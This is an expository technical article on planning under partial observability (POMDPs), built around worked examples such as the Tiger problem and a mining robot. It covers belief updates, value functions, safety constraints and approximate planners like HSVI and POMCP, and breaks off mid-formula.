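# Belief-state planning under partial observability, and what its guarantees are worth when the model is wrong

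## How does an agent plan when it cannot see the state it is in?

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions over time when their outcomes depend on a state that the agent cannot see and can only infer from unreliable signs. An engineer who hears a rattle in a machine has to decide whether to stop the line and open the machine. A robot can have a map of an office building and still not know whether it is in a corridor on the fourth floor or the same corridor on the seventh. The standard mathematical model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, name robotics, healthcare and logistics among its uses.

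The agent keeps a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, revises that distribution by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and follows the plan with the highest expected total reward.

Researchers studied this problem before it was called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Monahan (1982) treats Abraham Wald's work on sequential sampling as an early special case and credits Alvin Drake with the first explicit POMDP model. Åström (1965) brought the problem into control theory in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) worked out the shape of the optimal payoff, which exact algorithms have relied on ever since, and illustrated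 their model with machine maintenance. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the subject in the 1990s, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) restated the theory for them in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a planner that starts with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". Few agents have such a model in practice, but the theory that assumes one has to come first, because every later question is about which of its steps fail without a correct model.

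### The pieces of the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the same kind of problem with the state in plain view. Monahan recalls Ronald Howard's picture of it, a frog that jumps from lily pad to lily pad. In a POMDP the pond lies in fog, and the frog is no longer certain which pad it is on. The model has these parts:

- A set of *states*, the ways the world might be at a given moment. A state has to contain everything about the past that bears on the future (the Markov property).
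- A set of *actions*.
- *Transition probabilities* T(s′ | s, a): the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- A set of *observations*, and *observation probabilities* O(o | s′, a): the chance of observing o after taking action a and landing in state s′.
- *Rewards* R(s, a), which may be negative.
- A *starting belief*, the probabilities of the states before anything has happened.

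Planning also requires a rule for adding up rewards over time. With a finite horizon, the agent maximises the expected sum over a fixed number of steps. With an infinite horizon, it usually maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

Formal definitions differ in their details. Some put the observation before the transition, though Monahan shows that this makes no real difference. Control theorists tend to minimise costs, while computer scientists maximise rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues leave the starting belief out of their definition, while Kraske and colleagues include it. Including it is better because the agent can be mistaken about its starting belief too.

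The list has no separate category for information-gathering actions. Every action affects both the world and what the agent knows, and the agent weighs both effects in the same calculation. If the robot stops to ask the way, for example, it also uses up time, and if it drives into a wall, it also learns that it was in a dead end.

The list can also describe either the real world or the agent's model of it. The real process that turns hidden states into observations is the *observation channel*, and the agent's description of that process is its *observation model*. As long as the agent's model is correct, the two match, and the value the model predicts for a plan equals the plan's value in the world.

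### Keeping a belief

An agent with no memory chooses each action from its latest observation alone. In the office building, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best memoryless rule can perform arbitrarily badly. Remembering only the most probable state is an improvement, but the agent then has no record of how probable that state is. A lost robot should sometimes stop and read a sign, but if it keeps only its best guess, it cannot tell that it is lost.

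The POMDP agent therefore keeps the whole distribution. Write b(s) for the probability that it gives to state s. It takes action a and observes o. By Bayes' rule its new probability for a state s′ is

Pr(s′ | b, a, o) = Pr(o | s′, a) · Pr(s′ | b, a) / Pr(o | b, a).

The model supplies every term on the right, and the calculation goes in three steps.

1. *Predict.* Push the old belief through the transition probabilities. The predicted chance of s′ is Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), the sum over all the states from which the world could have come.
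2. *Reweight.* Multiply the predicted chance of each s′ by the likelihood of the observation there, O(o | s′, a).
3. *Normalise.* Divide by the total of these products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In one line:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a).

Engineers call a rule of this kind a *filter*. The divisor Pr(o | b, a) is the probability the agent assigned, one step earlier, to the observation it has now made. If the agent observes something that was impossible according to its model, this probability is zero and the rule is undefined.

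Kaelbling and colleagues work through a small case. Four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and cell 3 is the goal. The agent can observe only whether it is at the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops it. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east, but before it observes anything, the predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then does not see the goal, an observation with likelihood 0 in cell 3 and 1 in the others. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.667, gives a belief of 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the agent moves east again and still sees no goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so it has probably been in cell 4 all along, pushing against the east wall.

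### Why the belief can replace the history

The agent's history of actions and observations grows with every step, while its belief stays the same size. The agent can plan from the belief instead of the history without losing any information it needs.

If a history leads to belief b and the agent then takes action a, its expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The probability that it observes o is the divisor from the update rule, which depends on b and a, and the next belief depends on b, a and o. The history affects these quantities only through b. If two histories end in the same belief, any plan the agent follows from there therefore gives the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, so a plan that is best after one history is also best after the other. Statisticians would call the belief a *sufficient statistic* for the history. Monahan credits Charlotte Striebel with proving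 this for a wide class of control problems.

The argument assumes throughout that T and O are the true transition and observation probabilities. Monahan states explicitly that the decision maker in a POMDP knows every element of the process except the current state, and that problems with unknown transition probabilities belong to a separate literature on Bayesian control.

Since the belief carries everything relevant, one can treat the belief itself as the state of a new decision problem. The agent always knows its own belief, so the new problem is fully observed. This is the *belief MDP*. Its actions are the old ones. Its reward for taking action a at belief b is the average ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). From b, each possible observation o leads to one next belief, written b[a, o], with probability Pr(o | b, a). The optimal value V then satisfies the Bellman equation, the standard recursion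 for MDPs:

V(b) = maxₐ { ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b[a, o]) }.

The value of a belief is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next belief. The second term includes the benefit of gaining information, so an action with a negative immediate reward can still be the best one if the resulting observation turns a vague belief into a sharper one from which the agent can do well. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) sets out the same reduction to planning over beliefs for much more general state spaces, including continuous ones.

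The reward ρ looks odd at first because the agent seems to receive it for *believing* that it is in a good state. Cassandra and colleagues answer that the agent cannot deliberately delude itself, since the update rule determines its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues answer that, when the transition and observation models are correct, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states, so ρ is the true expected reward. The second answer is the stronger one, because an agent with a wrong observation model follows the same update rule and can still expect rewards that it will never receive.

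### Conditional plans and the shape of the value function

The belief MDP has a continuum of states, so a table cannot represent its solution. If the horizon is finite, we can avoid this problem by starting from the plans.

A *conditional plan* is a tree. It fixes the first action and then, for each possible observation, the plan to follow next. (Kaelbling and colleagues call it a policy tree.) Suppose plan p begins with action a and continues, after observation o, with the shorter plan pₒ. If the world starts in state s, the value of p is

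v(p, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) O(o | s′, a) v(pₒ, s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and observations o. Nothing in the tree refers to the belief. The tree responds to observations and to nothing else, so once the state is given, so is its expected reward. An agent that is unsure of the state can therefore just average:

v(p, b) = Σₛ b(s) v(p, s).

The value of a plan is a weighted sum with the probabilities b(s) as weights, so it is linear in the belief. A vector with one entry for each state is enough to compute its value for any belief. With two states, the value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the first state, and with three states it is a plane over a triangle.

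The agent picks the best plan for its current belief, so the optimal value is the maximum of v(p, b) over all plans p of the given length. Because there are finitely many such plans and each v(p, b) is linear in b, the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex in b. This result comes from *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. Åström had already written a short sequel on convexity, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II*.

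Convexity of the value function means that free information about the state never lowers expected value, as measured by the agent's own model. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two beliefs the agent should hold. An agent that learns the result can choose the best plan for each belief, while one that doesn't must choose a single plan for the mixture, which cannot do better on average. The value of the mixture is therefore at most the average of the two beliefs' values.

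Most plans can be discarded because, at every belief, some other plan does at least as well. Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which makes 27 two-step plans, and five of them determine the entire value function. The number of candidates still grows very quickly with the horizon, which is why exact planning works only on small problems. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the value function remains convex but may have infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as one likes.

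### One round of the Tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, each arrangement is equally likely. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, with a penalty of 1 each time. It hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85 and behind the wrong door with probability 0.15. These numbers come from Kaelbling and colleagues, whose version repeats forever with discounting. A single undiscounted round is easier to work out by hand, and adding the option to walk away with a reward of 0 makes it more instructive.

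Let x be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10x − 100(1 − x) = 110x − 100, which is linear in x. Opening the left-hand door has an expected reward of 10 − 110x, and walking away has a reward of 0. An agent that must decide at once should open a door only when it is at least 91% sure where the tiger is.

If the agent can listen once before acting, it can also follow the conditional plan "listen; if the sound comes from the left, open the right-hand door; otherwise walk away". This plan earns −1 + 0.85 × 10 = 7.5 if the tiger is on the left and −1 − 0.15 × 100 = −16 if it is on the right. The vector (7.5, −16) gives the line 23.5x − 16, which is higher than the line for walking away when x is above 0.681 and higher than the line for opening the door at once when x is below 0.971. With the mirror-image plan included, the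 value function for at most one listen has five straight pieces that form a shallow bowl, flat at 0 in the middle and rising to 10 at both ends. The plan "listen once, then open the door away from the sound" is not part of the value function, because it earns −7.5 wherever the tiger is and walking away earns 0.

The tiger does not move, so the prediction step changes nothing, and each sound multiplies the odds on its side by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67. After one sound from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. After two it is 0.970, and after three 0.995. A sound from the right exactly cancels one from the left, so the sequences "left" and "left, right, left" end in the same belief. The belief depends only on the *lead*, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other.

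The candidates are therefore plans of the form "listen until one side leads by n, then open the other door". The chance of opening the correct door is the belief at lead n. The average number of listens is the average final lead towards the true side divided by the average gain per listen. Each listen moves the lead towards the true side with probability 0.85 and away from it with probability 0.15, an average gain of 0.7. For n = 3, the final lead is on the true side with probability 0.9945 and on the wrong side with probability 0.0055, so its average is 3 × (0.9945 − 0.0055) = 2.967. Dividing by 0.7 gives an average of 4.24 listens.

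| Lead at which the agent opens | Belief at that point | Expected reward of opening | Average number of listens | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.89 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

A lead of three is the best of these and the best plan of any kind. At that lead the chance of error is 0.0055, so the agent meets the tiger about once in 183 rounds. An error yields 110 less than success, so the remaining uncertainty lowers the expected reward by 0.60. That is less than the penalty for one more listen, so even perfect information would not justify listening again. At a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68 and continuing to listen is worth 7.84. With a smaller lead, opening a door has a negative expected reward and walking away yields 0, while continuing to listen is worth 6.16 at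 a lead of one and 5.16 at the start.

An agent that starts with even odds never walks away, because its hearing is accurate enough. If listening were right only 65% of the time, and the agent knew this, every plan in the family would lose money on average, so it would do best to leave without listening.

The published problem has no such exit. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves at random behind one of the two doors and the game goes on. Cassandra and colleagues and Kaelbling and colleagues both report that the best discounted plan waits for a lead of only two. At 65% accuracy, it waits for a lead of five. The plan differs from the single-round one because each listen in a repeated game also postpones the next prize. If opening the door counts as a step, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step and waiting for a lead of three earns about 0.98, although waiting for three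 earns more per round.

### Plans with a fixed memory

An agent can follow the lead-of-three plan using a counter with seven positions, without computing probabilities while it acts. Five positions represent the leads at which it listens, and the other two represent the doors. This is a *finite-state controller*, a policy with a fixed number of memory states, or nodes, each with an action and a rule for moving to another node after an observation. Kraske and colleagues formally define a controller as a set of nodes, a starting node, a map from nodes to actions and a memory update. They let the update omit observations that cannot occur under the designer's model, because they hold that designers specify responses only to what they expect to be possible.

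A controller node can cover a range of beliefs. Cassandra and colleagues give the example of a four-by-four grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal, in the bottom right corner. The best controller has two nodes, one that moves down and one that moves right, and the agent alternates between them until it reaches the goal. Its belief is different each time it returns to the "down" node, but it can ignore the difference. Other problems need far more memory. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the size of a problem puts no bound on the size of its best controller. In the repeated Tiger problem, five nodes are enough when observations are 85% accurate, but eleven are needed at 65%.

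Controllers are also easy to evaluate. The current node and the state of the world together form a Markov chain, so solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of node and state, gives the controller's value. The equations can use different probabilities from those the designer planned with, which makes it possible to compute the value that a controller optimal under one model would have in a world that works differently.

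### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Calling a belief or a sensor model slightly wrong requires a measure of distance between probability distributions. The usual one in this field is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two beliefs b and c over a finite set of states, it equals ½ Σₛ |b(s) − c(s)|. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. In the Tiger round, the even starting belief and the belief after one sound are 0.35 apart. For a given position of the tiger, the distributions of sounds at 85% and 65% accuracy are 0.20 apart.

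Some authors use a different scale. Kara and Yüksel define the distance as the largest difference in expectation over all functions with values between −1 and 1, which is exactly twice the number above, so their scale runs from 0 to 2. Comparing bounds from different papers requires checking which convention each paper uses.

Total variation distance suits planning because it bounds errors in value. If a quantity varies over a range of width w, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most w times the total variation distance between them. In the Tiger round, the reward for opening a given door has a range of 110. When a second sound raises the belief from 0.85 to 0.97, the expected reward for opening the safer door rises by 110 × 0.12 = 13.2, from −6.5 to 6.7.

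## What exactly does the optimal plan guarantee?

In the single Tiger round, waiting for a lead of three is worth 5.16, and no other plan is worth more. The general guarantee has the same form. Let M be the agent's whole model, starting belief included, and let V(π; M) be the expected total reward of a policy π, computed from M. A policy π* is optimal if

V(π*; M) ≥ V(π; M)

for every policy π that chooses its actions from the same information, which is the starting belief and the actions and observations so far.

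The comparison excludes policies that use more information. An agent that could see through the doors would earn 10 in every round, and the best agent that has to listen earns about half of that. The comparison is also between average rewards. Someone who opens the left-hand door without listening gets the full 10 half the time, which the listening agent never does, because listening reduces its reward. The comparison includes randomised policies, but none of them can beat the best deterministic policy, because the value of a randomised policy is an average of the values of deterministic ones.

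Most importantly, the inequality is a statement about the model M. Kaelbling and colleagues derive optimal behaviour from an optimal belief-MDP policy "coupled with the correct state estimator", and the estimator is correct only if the model is. Kara and Yüksel emphasise that a policy also depends on the starting belief, although the usual notation omits it. If the real world differs from M, the inequality still holds for M, but it does not limit how badly π* can perform in the real world.

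### Free information

Suppose an agent with belief b may make an observation before it chooses a plan. The observation carries no penalty and leaves the state as it was. Observation o has likelihood O(o | s) in state s and leads to the belief bₒ. By Bayes' rule, Pr(o | b) bₒ(s) = O(o | s) b(s). In any given state the likelihoods of all the observations add up to 1, so summing over o gives

Σₒ Pr(o | b) bₒ(s) = b(s).

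The agent's possible next beliefs average out to its current one. Since the value of a plan p is linear in the belief,

Σₒ Pr(o | b) maxₚ v(p, bₒ) ≥ maxₚ Σₒ Pr(o | b) v(p, bₒ) = maxₚ v(p, b).

The left side is the value of observing before choosing a plan, and the right side is the value of choosing without observing. The inequality holds because the value function is convex. The two sides are equal only when a single plan is best after every possible observation.

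The Tiger round shows both cases. If the agent gets one free listen and must then decide, the sound leaves it 85% sure of the tiger's location, short of the 91% it needs to open a door. It walks away whatever it hears, so the listen is worth nothing. With two free listens, the sounds agree on the correct side with probability 0.7225 and on the wrong side with probability 0.0225. The agent walks away when they disagree, so the two listens together are worth 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975. An agent that valued each listen on its own would wrongly conclude that listening is worth nothing.

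The statistician I. J. Good published the standard form of the proof in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide to action than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Leonard Savage's 1954 proof to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Ramsey's note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* was published only in 1990 but is older than all of these, since he died in 1930. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to agents that remain unsure what they have observed.

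Hosiasson's version is the most useful one here because she kept two arguments separate. Torsell illustrates them with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads with probability 0.8, blue coins with probability 0.3, and the average coin with probability 0.5, so two coins in five are red. A bettor who can stake 1 at even odds on either side of each coin expects to gain nothing without seeing the colours. A bettor who sees them backs heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.48 per toss. One of Hosiasson's arguments assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies, and concludes that the better-informed bettor *really wins* at least as much. The other drops this assumption for the outcomes of the tosses, and concludes only that the better-informed bettor *expects* to win at least as much.

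Good's theorem is of the second kind. It holds for any agent that updates and chooses consistently, even if its model is false, because the agent computes both sides of the inequality from its own model. A bettor who had the two colours the wrong way round would expect to gain by looking but would actually lose.

The theorem also has conditions that are easy to overlook. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions. His counterexamples resemble Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted what the agent will do and arranged the payoffs accordingly. Wheeler summarizes the usual Bayesian reply that supposed exceptions involve information that is not actually free. Observations in a POMDP may not be free either. For example, an engineer who opens a machine to inspect it may damage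 it, so Good's theorem gives no reason to inspect it.

### Acting only when harm is improbable

A correct model also lets an agent control how often it does harm. Suppose it takes some risky action only when its belief gives harm a probability of at most ε. Let h range over the histories at which it takes the action, and let bₕ(harm) be the probability of harm that it computes there. Then

Pr(act and harm) = Σₕ Pr(h) bₕ(harm) ≤ ε Σₕ Pr(h) = ε Pr(act).

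On average, therefore, harm follows at most a fraction ε of the acts. If the agent acts many times, taking the same sum over all its acts shows that the expected number of harmful acts is at most ε times the expected number of acts.

The equality on the left holds only if the agent's beliefs are the true probabilities, as they are under a correct model. The bound holds separately at every history where the agent might stop, so it still holds when the agent chooses to listen until it is confident, even though that confidence may sometimes be accidental.

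Under the lead-of-three plan, whenever the agent opens a door in the Tiger round, it assigns a probability of 0.0055 to the tiger being behind that door. The bound is therefore exact, and the agent opens the wrong door in 0.55% of rounds.

This error rate applies to every round, so the harm accumulates. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent should expect to meet the tiger between five and six times, and it has a 99.6% chance of meeting it at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the agent needs an error rate of about one in 100,000, which requires a lead of seven. Reaching that lead takes ten listens on average, at which point the penalties for listening cancel out the prize and the agent would do just as well by not playing.

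### Plans that no rival beats everywhere

An agent with a list of candidate models M₁, M₂, … and a prior over them gets a different guarantee. If the prior gives each model a positive weight wᵢ, and π* maximises the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ V(π; Mᵢ), then no other policy does at least as well as π* in every listed model and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a larger weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of π*. Statisticians call a policy with this property *admissible*. Abraham Wald proved a converse. Under suitable conditions, for every policy there is one that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every model.

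The weights have to be positive. If a model has weight zero, two policies that tie in all the other models count as equally good, even if one is disastrous in the zero-weight model.

*Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016) contains the example that shows most clearly how little admissibility guarantees. A robot has to mine ore that is type 1 with probability 0.9 and type 2 with probability 0.1. Success is worth 100, and each step of delay halves the value (γ = ½). The robot has a special mining mode for each type, which succeeds immediately on the right ore and fails catastrophically on the wrong one. It also has a safe mode, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. Alternatively, it can take one step to identify the ore with an error-free sensor and then use the right special mode.

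| Plan | Value on type 1 | Value on type 2 | Value at the robot's belief | Worst possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 mode at once | 50 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Safe mode up to twice, then the sensor | 37 | 37 | 37 | 6.25 |
| Safe mode once, then the sensor | 35 | 35 | 35 | 12.5 |
| Sensor first | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Chatterjee and colleagues give the expected values of 45, 37 and 25 and the matching worst cases; the other entries in the table follow from the same numbers. If we treat each type of ore as a separate model, using the type-1 mode at once is optimal for the robot's prior and therefore admissible, although it fails every time on type-2 ore. Going to the sensor first is inadmissible, because repeating the safe mode has a higher expected value on either type. Yet the sensor-first plan is the only one there whose payoff is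 certain.

### How an optimal plan can risk catastrophe

The robot's optimal plan has a 10% chance of catastrophic failure. The example scores failure as 0, the same as finding no ore. Suppose failure instead brings a penalty L, which arrives when the prize would have arrived. The type-1 mode is then worth 45 − 0.05L, which is more than the safe mode's 37.5 as long as L is below 150. If the designer sets the penalty for losing the robot at 140, for example, it is still optimal to take a 10% chance of destroying it in order to finish sooner.

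The plan is still optimal, because expected utility weights the size of each outcome by its probability. For any finite penalty, a quicker prize can therefore outweigh a small enough chance of catastrophe. The Tiger agent's 0.55% error rate likewise results from the penalties of 100 for the tiger and 1 for listening. If the tiger's penalty were 10, the best plan would wait for a lead of only two and open the wrong door in 3% of rounds. An infinite penalty would not solve the problem, because in most realistic models every useful plan has some chance of catastrophe. The planner would then score them all at minus infinity and could not choose between them.

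### Safety as a separate condition

Many researchers therefore leave the rewards alone and add a condition that the plan has to satisfy. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a bad event ever happens. With a limit of 5%, the mining robot may not always use the type-1 mode, but it may toss a fair coin and use the type-1 mode on heads and the safe mode on tails. That plan fails 5% of the time and is worth 41.25. The best plan without a coin within the limit tries the safe mode once and then the type-1 mode, and it is worth only 39. So randomness can improve a plan under a constraint, although it gains nothing in an ordinary POMDP. Whoever set the limit probably didn't want this, because after heads the robot goes ahead with a 10% belief that it is about to fail.

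Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object on similar grounds to a common alternative, the averaged constraint. Such a planner averages a measure of safety over the belief, sums it over time, averages again over possible future observations, and only then compares the result with a limit. Safe futures can therefore offset dangerous ones, and they argue that this ensures safety only in limited cases. They add that many planners check the constraint only from the present moment. The agent enforces the constraint afresh when it replans a step later, so the future it planned for differs from what it will do. Their method constrains the beliefs that may arise, before and after each observation, and removes unsafe actions during the search.

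A related technique, *shielding*, blocks any action that breaks a safety rule. Zhitnikov and Indelman warn that applying a shield outside the planner leads to worse plans, because the planner still bases its plans on actions that the shield will later block.

A *payoff threshold* is stricter. Chatterjee and colleagues require every possible run of a plan to have a payoff of at least t, then choose the plan with the highest expected value among those that qualify. With t = 5, the mining robot's best plan is to try the safe mode up to twice and then use the sensor.

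Before the robot acts, their method computes the best payoff the robot can guarantee from each set of states it might be in. During the run, the robot may take an action only if the immediate reward plus the discounted guarantee is at least the payoff still needed to reach t. An ordinary planner then maximises expected value over the permitted actions. Suppose t = 12 and the safe mode has failed once. Because a step of delay halves all later rewards, the robot now needs a payoff of 24 from the present step. Trying the safe mode again would guarantee only 12.5, while the sensor guarantees 25, so the sensor is the only permitted action.

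For this kind of planning, the robot has to remember the payoff it still needs as well as its belief. A failed attempt with the safe mode reveals nothing about the ore, so the belief stays at 0.9 and 0.1. Yet with t = 5, the robot should try the safe mode again after one failure and turn to the sensor after two. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) relax the requirement so that the payoff only has to reach the threshold with a specified probability, and present the first algorithm for that problem.

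*Almost-sure avoidance* requires the bad event to have probability zero. Like a payoff threshold that every run must meet, it depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, not on how likely they are. Replacing the robot's 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.5 and 0.5 would leave the column of worst payoffs unchanged. Worst-case guarantees are therefore much more robust than expected values to errors in the positive probabilities, but they can fail completely if the model leaves out a possibility. If the robot's sensor misread the ore one time in a thousand, the sensor-first plan would risk catastrophe, and no plan could guarantee a positive payoff.

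*Barrier certificates* come from control theory, where engineers use them to prove that a system stays out of a dangerous region without simulating every path it could take. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, apply the idea to beliefs. They count the agent as safe at a given time if its belief gives the unsafe states a total probability of at most λ. The certificate is a function of time and belief that satisfies these conditions:

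- It is negative at the starting belief.
- It is positive at every belief that exceeds the limit λ at the time in question.
- It never increases from one step to the next, whatever action the agent takes and whatever it observes.

A function that starts below zero and never increases cannot become positive, so the belief cannot exceed the limit at that time. The update rule is a ratio of polynomials in the belief, so Ahmadi and colleagues can search for certificates with standard optimisation software. If the designer has fixed a policy, the last condition needs to hold only for the actions that policy would take.

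Since the certificate covers every sequence of observations, it remains valid even if some observations are much more common than the model predicts. But it certifies only the agent's belief. The proof updates this belief using the agent's own transition and observation probabilities, and if these are wrong, the belief in danger can stay below λ while the real danger is far above it. The same holds for a chance constraint. Under the coin-tossing plan, the mining robot fails in 5% of runs if one deposit in ten is of type 2. If half of them are, it fails in 25% of runs, although the plan still satisfies the constraint by the robot's own calculation.

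### The premises

For the optimal plan to be the best one in the world as well as in the model, all of the following must hold:

- **Starting belief.** The robot's plan is worth 45 only if nine deposits in ten are of type 1. If half are, it is worth 25, and the safe mode would have earned 37.5.
- **Transition probabilities.** If the tiger could change doors between listens, old sounds would be weaker evidence than the agent takes them to be.
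- **Observation model.** If the agent's hearing is right 65% of the time and its model says 85%, a lead of three points to the wrong door in 13.5% of rounds, and listening can leave the agent worse off than walking away at once.
- **Utility.** The rewards, and the rule for adding them up, must rank the outcomes as the people affected would. No improvement in the robot's beliefs would correct a reward function that scores its destruction as 0.
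- **Exact updating.** The agent must apply Bayes' rule without approximation.
- **Exact optimisation.** The planner must find the best policy, and a policy that merely looks good will not do.

Not every result depends on all the conditions listed. The 0.55% bound on wrong doors would hold for any agent that has correct beliefs and opens a door only at a lead of three or more, even if its utilities were wrong or its plan were not optimal. Good's theorem holds even when the model is wrong, provided that the agent updates and optimises exactly, but it concerns only what the agent expects. Even with a correct model, an agent may be unable to update or optimise exactly, because both may require more computation than it can carry out.

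## How close do real planners come to the optimal plan?

A conditional plan for a problem with two observations is a tree that doubles in width at every step. A t-step plan has 2^t − 1 nodes, and with three actions to choose from at each node, there are 3^(2^t − 1) possible plans. The Tiger problem therefore has 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and 14,348,907 four-step plans. The number of eight-step plans has 122 digits.

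Discarding plans that are never best helps, but nobody expects a method that avoids the growth in every problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time. Planning is hard because choices alternate with chance events. The value of an action now depends on the best response to each observation that could follow, which in turn depends on the best response to each observation after that.

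*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) showed that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some plan has a value above a given threshold. This holds even with discounting, but there it rules out only exact answers, because rewards more than t steps away add at most γ^t R/(1 − γ) to the value, where R is the largest reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards of up to 100, getting within 1 of the optimal value this way means planning 149 steps ahead, which is far too many to list every plan.

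Practical planners therefore settle for a plan that is close to optimal. They differ in how much they can prove about the remaining distance.

### Closing in from both sides

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, plans before the agent starts to act and keeps two bounds on the optimal value. The lower bound is a set of plans, each stored as a vector of values. No plan is worth more than the optimal one, so the highest of these values at a belief never exceeds the optimal value there. The upper bound is a set of beliefs, each paired with a number that the optimal value there cannot exceed. HSVI interpolates between those beliefs, which still gives an upper bound because the value function is convex. The lower bound can start from plans that repeat a single action, and the upper bound from the value the agent would have if it could see the state.

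The planner then runs a series of trials.

1. At the starting belief, take the action with the highest *upper* bound. If the action is worse than it looks, the trial will lower its bound and expose it. Choosing by the lower bound could leave a better action unexamined forever.
2. Among the possible observations, follow the one whose next belief contributes most to the uncertainty, counting the gap between its bounds in proportion to its probability.
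3. Continue until the gap is too small to matter at the starting belief. Because of discounting, the planner can tolerate larger gaps further down.
4. Go back up the path and recompute both bounds at every belief on it with the Bellman equation.

HSVI stops when the gap at the starting belief falls below a chosen tolerance ε, at which point the value of its plan under the model is within ε of optimal.

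In the single Tiger round, the starting lower bound is 0, the value of walking away, and the upper bound is 10, the value if the agent could see through the doors. To simplify the hand calculation, every trial here follows three sounds from the same side (HSVI's own rule would sometimes pick others), and mirror-image beliefs share their bounds. Once one side leads by three sounds, opening the door is worth 9.40 and listening again is worth at most 10 − 1 = 9, so the two bounds meet there in the first trial. The tighter bounds then spread back to the start.

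| Trials completed | Lower bound at the start | Upper bound at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 6.88 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 5.82 |
| 3 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| 4 | 5.04 | 5.26 |

The optimal value is 5.16. Four trials locate it to within about a fifth of a point without listing any plans.

A later method, SARSOP, concentrates on the beliefs that the agent would reach under an optimal plan. In *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees*, Barenboim and Indelman write that SARSOP handles larger problems than HSVI, but that both methods must compute a complete belief at every node of the search. In a problem with many millions of states, computing even one such belief takes a lot of computation.

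### Searching from sampled states

An online planner chooses only its next action, takes it, and plans again from its new belief. The best-known example is POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), from Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called *particles*, and needs only a simulator of the problem.

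Each simulation starts by drawing one particle and pretending that it is the true state. The planner picks an action, the simulator returns a next state, an observation and a reward, and the planner moves to the branch of its search tree for that action and observation. At a history h it picks the action a with the highest score

Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)),

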